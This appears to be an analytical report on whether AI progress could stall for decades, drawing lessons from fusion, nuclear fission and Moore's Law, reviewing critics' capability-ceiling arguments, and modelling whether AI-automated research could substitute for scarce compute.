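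The slump lasted about twenty years by some measures. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). But those figures measure money and interest, and the best systems kept improving, often under names other than AI. In 1984 IBM had a speech recognizer with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but it needed a mainframe overnight to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Neural networks began reading handwritten numbers on cheques in 1996, although Lighthill had judged handwriting recognition completely out of reach.

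The collapse of expert systems is therefore weak evidence that AI progress can stop for decades. It is better evidence that one approach can fail while researchers outside the mainstream develop its replacement. Developing a similar replacement for large language models would require people working on other methods, with enough computing power to test their ideas.

### Fusion power

Fusion comes closest to the kind of halt that the argument needs. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and the nuclei join and release energy. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what this requires. The reactions must heat the plasma at least as fast as it loses heat, which for the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, means roughly:

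n × T × τ ≥ 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV is about 12 million degrees), and τ is the time in seconds the plasma takes to lose its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the values experiments had achieved. They caution that Lawson's criterion is only one of many equally important conditions for a commercial power plant.

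The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would control fusion within two decades. Few people then understood how easily a plasma becomes unstable. In the machines of the 1950s and 1960s, heat escaped far faster than simple theory predicted. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnetic fields. Over the next three decades, the product in Lawson's formula rose about ten-thousandfold, doubling roughly every two years, the same pace as Moore's Law.

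Progress in tokamak fusion stalled after 1997. That year the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of 0.67. JET had not beaten that ratio when it closed in 2023. Its planned successor, ITER, should reach a ratio of 10, but needs about ten times the volume of plasma because larger plasmas hold their heat longer. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed ITER in 1985. In 2006 governments signed the agreement to build it, and under a schedule announced in 2024 it will begin research in 2034 and use the full fuel mixture in 2039.

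Fusion researchers in the 1950s were surprised by how unstable plasma was, and the problem delayed them by about a decade. The longer halt after 1997 was predictable from the programme's funding. A 1976 plan for the American fusion programme projected a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005 at the higher funding levels it considered and no plant at the lowest, and actual budgets later fell below even the lowest level. In 1986 the government finished a machine in California that had cost over $300 million, then shut it down before it had run any experiments.

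Progress continued in some areas. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), an update to Wurzel and Hsu's survey, cites an experiment at an American laboratory that used lasers instead of magnets and exceeded Lawson's criterion. In December 2022 the laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about a hundred times that much from the grid.

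In both fusion and AI, each improvement can require a machine several times as expensive as the last, so progress can halt before reaching any physical limit because nobody will pay for the next machine.

### Nuclear fission

The expansion of nuclear power in the US halted even though fission reactors worked. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors between 1974 and 1978 and later cancelled every one. The next order that led to finished reactors came in 2008, about 35 years after the previous one. It was for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024.

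Nuclear plant construction stalled for several reasons. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed the plants. Interest rates rose, which hurt projects that take a decade to earn anything. Regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Critics had pointed to rising construction costs by the early 1970s, but few people foresaw the slowdown in demand growth or when an accident would happen.

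France made the opposite choice, although the physics was the same. Its state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and by about 1990 they supplied three-quarters of the country's electricity. Worldwide, the number of operating reactors has stayed between about 400 and 450 since the late 1980s, as new reactors in Asia replaced those that closed elsewhere. Nuclear power is the clearest case of politics and cost together holding a technology back for decades. The halt also slowed engineering, because companies that build few reactors get little practice at building them cheaply.

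In *AI Timelines*, Cotra expected a milder version of this to affect AI. When a technology attracts enough attention, more people gain a stake in it and slow it down. Companies become more careful about what they release, and governments add rules. Kokotajlo had assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by no more than a year. The history of fission suggests that such a delay can last much longer, at least in one country.

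### How Moore's Law kept its pace

Moore's Law lasted far longer than engineers expected. Around 1980 many specialists thought that light could not print features much smaller than a micrometre, because its wavelength was too long. Chipmakers overcame this limit with shorter wavelengths, better lenses and patterns that corrected for blurring, and by about 2005 they were printing features less than a tenth of a micrometre wide.

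In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In every industry they examined, research effort rose while progress per researcher fell. A programme can therefore look steady from outside while each step gets much harder.

The economist Brad DeLong questions whether this means that ideas are harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* sets out the objection: after 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so today's researchers add far more transistors with each doubling than earlier ones did. It is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. The objection is fair, but it is more about the word "harder" than about the practical problem, which is that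 anyone who wants another doubling still has to pay for the larger effort.

An 18-fold increase in research effort over roughly 22 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would instead take about 14% longer than the one before. If the first took two years, a doubling would take between four and five years after two decades. That is a large slowdown, but it would take more than a century for the pace to fall to a tenth of its original level.

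AI research need not follow the same curve, and its methods may be running out of easy improvements faster. Even so, the calculation suggests that a hiring freeze alone would do little to cause a stall, and AI that does AI research could replace some of the lost effort.

### Is AI the same kind of programme?

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that several fields took centuries to solve their central problems and that AI could be another. This supports the argument's second premise, but the fields that stalled differed from today's AI in important ways.

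Early AI researchers depended on a few government sponsors because they had little to sell, so one hostile report or change in the law could do great damage. Today's developers have large revenues and private investors in several countries. But a few companies still pay for most of the computing power, and if they lost confidence, the result could be a collapse like that of the late 1980s on a far larger scale.

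AI researchers can also try new ideas much faster than fusion researchers can. ITER will have taken about fifty years from proposal to first experiments, while the longest useful training run takes about nine months and small experiments take days. If an unforeseen obstacle appeared in 2030, researchers could make thousands of attempts to get around it before 2050. This is a reason to expect a shorter halt in AI than in fusion, unless testing a solution required machines that nobody could afford.

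### Unforeseen help and selective memory

Surprises can speed a field up as well as slow it down. In 1983, a leading AI textbook dismissed learning with neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had succeeded. Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers, which is the basis of today's AI. In the 2010s, neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another, according to a later column in *Communications of the ACM*. If unknowns are as likely to speed progress as to slow it, they should widen a forecast in both directions instead of only moving it later.

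Whether surprises mostly hinder or help may depend on the field. davidconrad, a commenter on an online forum, had found that surprises in civil engineering and product launches were mostly blockers, but saw them as more evenly balanced in computer chips and solar panels. One explanation is that a single problem can delay a whole bridge, since every part has to work, while a broad research field needs only one of many approaches to succeed. Builders' experience may also reflect optimistic forecasts more than obstacles, since people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

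The balance also depends on the period in question. Cotra noted in the dialogue that when people ask whether something will happen within four years, nearly every doubt is a reason to expect it later, because there is little room for it to happen sooner. Over twenty years, people have much more time to do large and difficult things. An unknown obstacle could easily ruin a forecast for 2030, but it would cause a stall only if it also remained in place despite two decades of unforeseen solutions.

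The choice of comparison cases can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, counts two past AI winters and warns of a third unless developers find fundamentally new methods. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, only one of those winters remains. Someone who picked solar panels, Moore's Law and the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early, would conclude that hard programmes usually succeed.

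Selective memory also biases the sample. Fusion is famous for being late, while few people write histories of technologies that improved on schedule. Many other lines of research ended so early and quietly that they have been forgotten, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. A fair count would follow every programme that looked promising at a given date, including the forgotten ones. The cases above were not chosen this way, so the share of them that halted cannot be used to estimate how often research programmes halt.

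### A base rate from the length of the run

There is a way to get a number without choosing comparison cases. The current run of progress in AI began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so it has lasted 14 years. Suppose that the present is a random moment in a run of total length T. The fraction of the run that has already passed, 14/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The run ends within five more years if T is at most 19, which means that the fraction is at least 14/19. The chance of that is:

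1 − 14/19 = 5/19, or about 26%

This is a weak guide, partly because the answer depends on where the run began.

| Starting point | Length so far | Chance of ending within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that gave AI its name | 70 years | 7% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 26% |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 6 years | 45% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 71% |

Each date is defensible, and the method gives no way to choose between them. The present is also not a random moment, because people are asking when AI progress will end after a period in which it has been fast and expensive. The calculation also ignores everything known about chips, money and data. Most importantly, a run could end without a stall if progress moved to a new method that historians would count as a separate run.

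The same rule would have been little help with Moore's Law. In 1979, when that trend was also 14 years old, the rule would have given a 26% chance that it would end by 1984. It would have given the same chance, 14/54, that the trend would last at least another 40 years, which is roughly how long it lasted.

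## Do today's methods lack something nobody knows how to supply?

Today's models learn very little from experience once training ends, need far more examples than people do, and make mistakes that go unnoticed when no computer can check the work. Several prominent researchers argue that faults like these set a limit that more chips and text cannot raise. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 refute the strongest version of this claim, that language models cannot create new knowledge. They do not show whether AI can become as good at work that is hard to check or offers few examples to learn from. A limit on that kind of work could cause a stall only if much further progress depended on the missing ability and researchers went twenty years without finding a way to supply it.

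### The case for a ceiling

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of the view that today's methods lack something. A language model learns what people have written about the world. LeCun thinks intelligence also requires a world model, which predicts how the world will change after each possible action and so lets a machine plan. Brown University (2026) reports that in a lecture he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In November 2026 he repeated that training on text alone will never get AI to that level, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

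The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more concerned with reasoning. He argues that neural networks recognize patterns well but apply general rules unreliably, so developers should combine them with conventional programs that follow explicit rules. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that high benchmark scores do not show that a system can handle unfamiliar situations flexibly.

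Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, takes a milder view. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he roughly divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so he expects the research to succeed.

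Some writers on online forums are more pessimistic. They describe the gaps as separate scientific problems, including continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency and reliability, and argue that language models have made no progress on any of them. They think it is impossible to predict when a basic problem will be solved if nobody understands it yet.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 survey of scaling's critics, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Even a permanent gap in one ability, such as driving, would not be a stall if models kept getting better at chemistry and law.

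### Learning after training

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but it loses that text when the session ends unless a program saves notes. If an office worker reads and hears 50,000 words a day, or about 67,000 tokens, those words would fill a million-token window in 15 working days.

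Developers could keep adjusting the parameters while people use the model, but this leads to catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same parameters, so training it on new material overwrites some of what it learned. Researchers described the problem in 1989. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the forgetting but requires more computation.

Sutskever considers continual learning central. In a passage reposted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he points out that people know far less than a model and rely on learning as they go. He compares the AI he has in mind to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn.

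Researchers could test for this ability by giving a model a job for six months and comparing its last month with its first. A new employee usually improves a lot in that time. If the model did no better, even with its own notes to read, it would lack the ability. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) carried an unconfirmed report in August that Sutskever's company had a model that updates its parameters as it reads. Such a model would be a step towards continual learning, but it would still have to pass a test like this one.

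Frequent retraining is a partial substitute. A developer can include recent material when it trains its next version, or train the same base model further, as Cursor did. This works for knowledge that many customers share, but less well for one company's habits or one patient's history, which still have to go into notes.

### Learning from as little as a person does

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on that much text or less. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 250,000 times the roughly 130 million tokens in 100 million words. Rewriting text and training on it more intensively might together stretch it 13-fold, which would close only a fifth of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

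The comparison is a little unfair, because V4-Pro has also learned far more than a 13-year-old about medicine, law and dozens of languages. Learning grammar takes much less text. The winning entry in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words.

LeCun objects to counting only words, because children also learn by looking. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* gives his estimate that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received:

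16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 = 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

By this count, the child has had as much data as the model. But people who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so sight cannot explain most of the difference. Evolution has also prepared the brain to learn, though the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store much knowledge.

Driving is LeCun's favourite example. After the Riemann proof, he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while car companies have billions of hours of recordings but still no car that can drive anywhere a person can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is about 100,000 waking hours, still at least 10,000 times less than the recordings. A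 stronger reply is that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Their developers got a useful product despite inefficient learning, because they could collect enough data.

The best test is a task that no training data covers, such as a new board game the model knows only from its rules. Games have been a weak point. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes each, before it began practising against itself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, by next year. If models still failed at unfamiliar games several years after that, the case for a lasting gap would be much stronger.

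### Learning from video

A language model can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but it can't do this for every possible next frame of a video because there are too many. Even a 100-by-100 grid of black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible versions. Many details in a video, such as exactly how leaves move in the wind, are also impossible to predict and not worth predicting.

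LeCun's approach trains a network to summarize each stretch of video as a list of numbers and to predict the summary of a missing stretch. Because the network doesn't have to predict the pictures themselves, it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. In 2025 Meta trained a model this way on over a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms controlled by the model picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them to the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts.

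Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in October 2026 claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If this holds up, it is evidence against a long stall, because researchers would already have a promising replacement. LeCun also says that language models are "completely useless" for video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He exaggerates, since Google's Gemini models already accept video, but robots remain far behind chatbots.

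In a Tufts University study from early 2026, robot-control models did not learn the general rule for solving a puzzle, but a conventional planning program could supply it. The study, described in Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, used the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, which takes 7 moves, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which takes 15 moves and which the models had not seen before, they always failed. A hybrid of a neural network and a planning program succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four.

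A household test would be harder, because no program contains the rules for an untidy bedroom. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. That would weaken LeCun's claim considerably if the robots could also do it in unfamiliar homes.

### Staying reliable over long tasks

An agent that leaves a mistake uncorrected in 1% of its steps will finish a 1,000-step job without such a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed 99.9% of the time, it would have to reduce these mistakes to one step in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement. If the error rate halved every year, that would take about 13 years. Sutskever said in 2023 that he did not expect AI to disappoint economically, but that if it did, unreliability would be the most likely reason.

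A lasting gap would show up as an error rate that stopped falling from one generation of models to the next. Results in mathematics suggest that it is still falling. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the probability of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million.

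The models did not have to be that reliable on their own. The proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again until it finds a correct one. When nothing can reject a bad draft, the results are worse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to over 250,000 pages, and that its author called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did not match the Lean code released with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

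### New knowledge and new concepts

The mathematician Alain Connes said the seven Millennium Prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers" when a mathematics institute chose them in 2000, according to The Week's *Proof*. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. On November 20, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the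 late 1970s. The proofs show that no manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, although the similar-looking determinant is easy to compute.

These proofs refute the claim that language models can only do what people already know how to do. Navier–Stokes is the weakest of the three examples because human mathematicians were close to a solution, as NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) explains. The Riemann proof also depended on human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the model for months. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the human contribution was to choose two ideas from a simpler setting and find the right place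 to combine them. Claude then took the work much further, and made one suggestion so strange that Alpöge expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

It is harder to judge whether models can form new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A proof therefore suggests that Claude and Alpöge found one or the other, but Marcus notes that nobody has yet extracted a new technique from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more positive about OpenAI's earlier results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he says a set of 372 papers contains clever new ideas that mathematicians could use once they understood them. The best test will be whether other people name an idea from these proofs and use it on unrelated problems. If they do, a model will have helped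 to form a new concept.

Choosing what to work on is a separate ability. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that mathematics also consists of asking new questions, building theories and connecting separate fields. People had already posed all three of the problems above. A model trained only on old text could test this more directly. If it had read nothing written after 1913 and proposed general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, it would have formed a new concept without help from later physics. But failure would mean little, because such models have so little text to train on.

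### Work that a computer cannot check

The remaining version of the ceiling claim is about fields that have nothing like Lean. In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's results could be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check answers. The Riemann proof did not settle this. Marcus points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people spent years writing, and that biology, business and robotics have no equivalent.

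People who worry about fast progress draw much the same boundary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2025, Litt listed unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the obstacles. Mathematics with Lean largely avoids both, so the 2026 proofs are weak evidence of how AI will do in fields where those obstacles remain.

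Many important questions have testable answers, but the tests are slow. A model can attempt thousands of proofs a day, while a clinical trial may take five years, so only four can be run in a row over two decades. Simulations and early laboratory results can replace some of this waiting if they predict the final outcome well. Where they don't, AI could improve slowly for decades even with plenty of computing power. But AI progress overall would stall only if it also slowed in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check quickly.

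### Carlini's case for wide uncertainty

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, argued that people should take both rapid progress and a plateau seriously. He would not have been surprised if models surpassed human experts at most mental work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways.

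Carlini compares the ceiling argument to a warning that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or better balloons. Physics explains why towers and balloons can't get there, but no known law sets a limit for language models. Critics have instead listed things that models would supposedly never do. Carlini had made such predictions too, and had doubted that predicting the next word could produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

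By 2025, models had begun to overcome several other supposed limits. They could solve some puzzles from fewer than four examples. In one study, a model trained on weak players' chess games learned to play better than any of them. Models could also get around the fixed amount of computation per token by reasoning in many steps. Carlini thought the creation of new knowledge might be the last barrier, but found it hard to define, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. Within 20 months, models had created new knowledge in mathematics.

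Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle to stop exponential improvement, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be. Carlini's only reason was that scaling anything up by many orders of magnitude tends to expose unforeseen problems. Like Erdil's argument from unknown obstacles, this is a reason to be uncertain, but not to expect a halt of twenty years in particular. Carlini's example of a plateau, the American moon programme, ended because the government cut its funding, not because an ability was missing.

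### How to recognize a gap that will last

A missing ability can look the same whether researchers are two years from supplying it or forty. Failure alone separates the two cases slowly. Suppose a gap is equally likely to be ordinary, with a 20% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. If five years pass without a solution, the probability that it is hard rises from 50% to:

0.98^5 / (0.98^5 + 0.8^5) = 73%

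After ten years it would be 88%. These rates are invented, but with any similar numbers, a stall that began in 2030 would be hard to recognize before the late 2030s.

Other evidence can arrive sooner. If an ability improves steadily with each generation of models, as reliability would if error rates kept halving, ordinary development can probably provide it. If the ability stays flat while training compute grows a hundredfold, more of the same inputs will not help. A small working example of a new method is also a good sign, because developers then mostly have to scale it up. Such examples already exist for learning from video, but there are fewer for continual learning.

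Catastrophic forgetting has been a known problem for 37 years, but for most of that time developers could simply train a new model, so they had little reason to spend heavily on a solution. The problem may therefore be less hard than its age suggests. Sutskever's and LeCun's companies have now raised billions of dollars between them to work on how machines learn. If well-funded groups tried many different methods for a decade and none worked even on a small scale, that would be much stronger evidence of a gap that could last for decades.

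## Could AI that does AI research prevent a stall?

AI that does AI research could turn a stall into a milder slowdown if research effort can replace some of the computing power that experiments need. The main published study of this question reaches opposite conclusions depending on how one counts experiments. In 2026 AI assistance probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no clear speed-up. Both companies' computing power was still growing quickly, so neither result is strong evidence of how much AI could help research when computing power is scarce.

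### How the feedback works

Developing a better model takes ideas, code, experiments and judgement about the results. A capable model can do some of this work and so help produce a more capable model, which can do more of it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two paths for this feedback. Today's algorithms affect how easy it is to find better ones, and they produce better models, which help with the search. A shortage of people, compute or data can weaken the feedback.

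Work that only people can do is one limit on how much AI can speed up research. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, research would go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each advance in AI gets more research out of the same computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that need a person, which raises this limit. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is the input most likely to run short in a stall.

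### Research effort and compute in one equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, or how much a developer gets out of each FLOP, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F combines research effort with the compute available for experiments, and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A is harder to find than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for transistors.

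The answer to the stall question depends mostly on F:

F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is the combined research effort of people and AI, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough effort can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on F.

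Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then raises L to 100 while K stays the same. If σ is 2.58, then s is 0.613 and 100^s is 16.8. The average of 1 and 16.8 is 8.9, and raising that to the power 1/0.613 gives an F of about 35.

| σ | F after a hundredfold rise in effort | Highest possible F | Speed-up if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to replace) | 35 | No limit | 6-fold |
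| 1 | 10 | No limit | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.4-fold |
| 0 (impossible to replace) | 1 | 1 | None |

In the first row, the extra researchers make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments and testing ideas on small models first. In the last row, progress depends on large experiments, so a company with enough chips for ten of them a month gets ten results a month, no matter how many researchers it has.

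### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee, and they did. Compute per employee rose 2.58% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, so their estimate of σ is 2.58.

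The second estimate counts experiments instead of FLOP. It assumes that experiments must grow with a company's best models to stay useful. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers could not do without the experiments. This version puts σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra research effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

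Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. There is also reason to doubt the first estimate, because if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. In one check that calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

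AI might also reduce how large experiments need to be. If a company can predict the results of a full-scale run from a run a thousandth the size, it can do a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Khatri and colleagues showed a similar skill when they predicted the second half of a long reinforcement learning run from the first. If AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they could keep easing the bottleneck without new chips.

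### Why Ege Erdil expects a bottleneck

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that AI could speed up its own development without much more compute. First, a researcher's job includes far more than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Second, AI research also needs real-world data and compute for experiments, which would probably limit progress if developers multiplied research effort many times over without adding much of either. Third, many important improvements take a lot of compute to discover and work only at large scale.

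Erdil does not consider these arguments very strong, and gives about even odds of a self-sustaining software speed-up if they fail. Overall, Erdil gives a 10% chance that within the next decade algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Preventing a stall would take much less than that, because if compute growth slowed sharply, AI would only have to keep methods improving at roughly their present rate.

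### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Algorithmic progress has contributed almost as much to AI as additional compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* similarly attributes yearly growth of 3-fold to algorithms, 2.5-fold to investment and 1.5-fold to better chips, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Google ma plan obrony przed zbuntowaną AI. Sabotaż botów to realny scenariusz*. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of the combined growth.

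Forecasters often assume that gains from better methods would continue if compute stopped growing. That is reasonable if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes another possibility, in which a new method gives larger gains to developers with more compute. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, such a method would make the line steeper instead of shifting the whole line upwards.

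Suppose an old method's error falls in proportion to C^-0.05 and a new method's to C^-0.06, where C is compute relative to a small test run. At the scale of the test, the new method saves no compute. With a thousand times as much compute, the old method would need about four times as much as the new one to reach the same error, and with a million times as much, about 16 times. A developer who could do only the small run would see no reason to adopt the new method.

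The 2024 study looked for this effect in data on published models and judged it negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion through experiments. Earlier estimates implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the known innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Most of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The largest was the switch from older networks to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another was the better division of compute between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The 2025 study concludes that limits on compute could make such improvements less valuable and harder to discover, and so slow algorithmic progress substantially.

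The experiments are better evidence than curves fitted to published results, which mix many changes together. But a method that helps at large scale can sometimes be discovered at a smaller one. In 2017, Google researchers trained the larger of the first two Transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. If compute levelled off in the 2030s, developers would still have enormous machines to run such methods on. They would lose only the extra benefit of machines getting larger every year.

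### What slower compute growth would do

The equation can show how a long slowdown in compute would affect algorithms. Once A grows at a steady rate, its logarithmic growth rate is λ/(1 − φ) times that of F. With illustrative values of 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for φ, A grows 3.2-fold a year if F grows fivefold a year along with compute. This is close to the published estimates.

If AI can take over research but can't replace experiments, F grows only as fast as compute. If AI can also replace experiments, F is limited by the number of AI researchers a company can run. That number rises with both compute and A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. The multiplier then increases from λ/(1 − φ), or 0.71, to λ/(1 − φ − λ), or 2.5.

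| Compute growth a year | Can AI effort replace experiments? | Algorithm growth a year | Combined pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | No | 1.3-fold | 25% |
| 1.5-fold | Yes | 2.8-fold | 51% |
| 1.13-fold | No | 1.1-fold | 8% |
| 1.13-fold | Yes | 1.4-fold | 16% |

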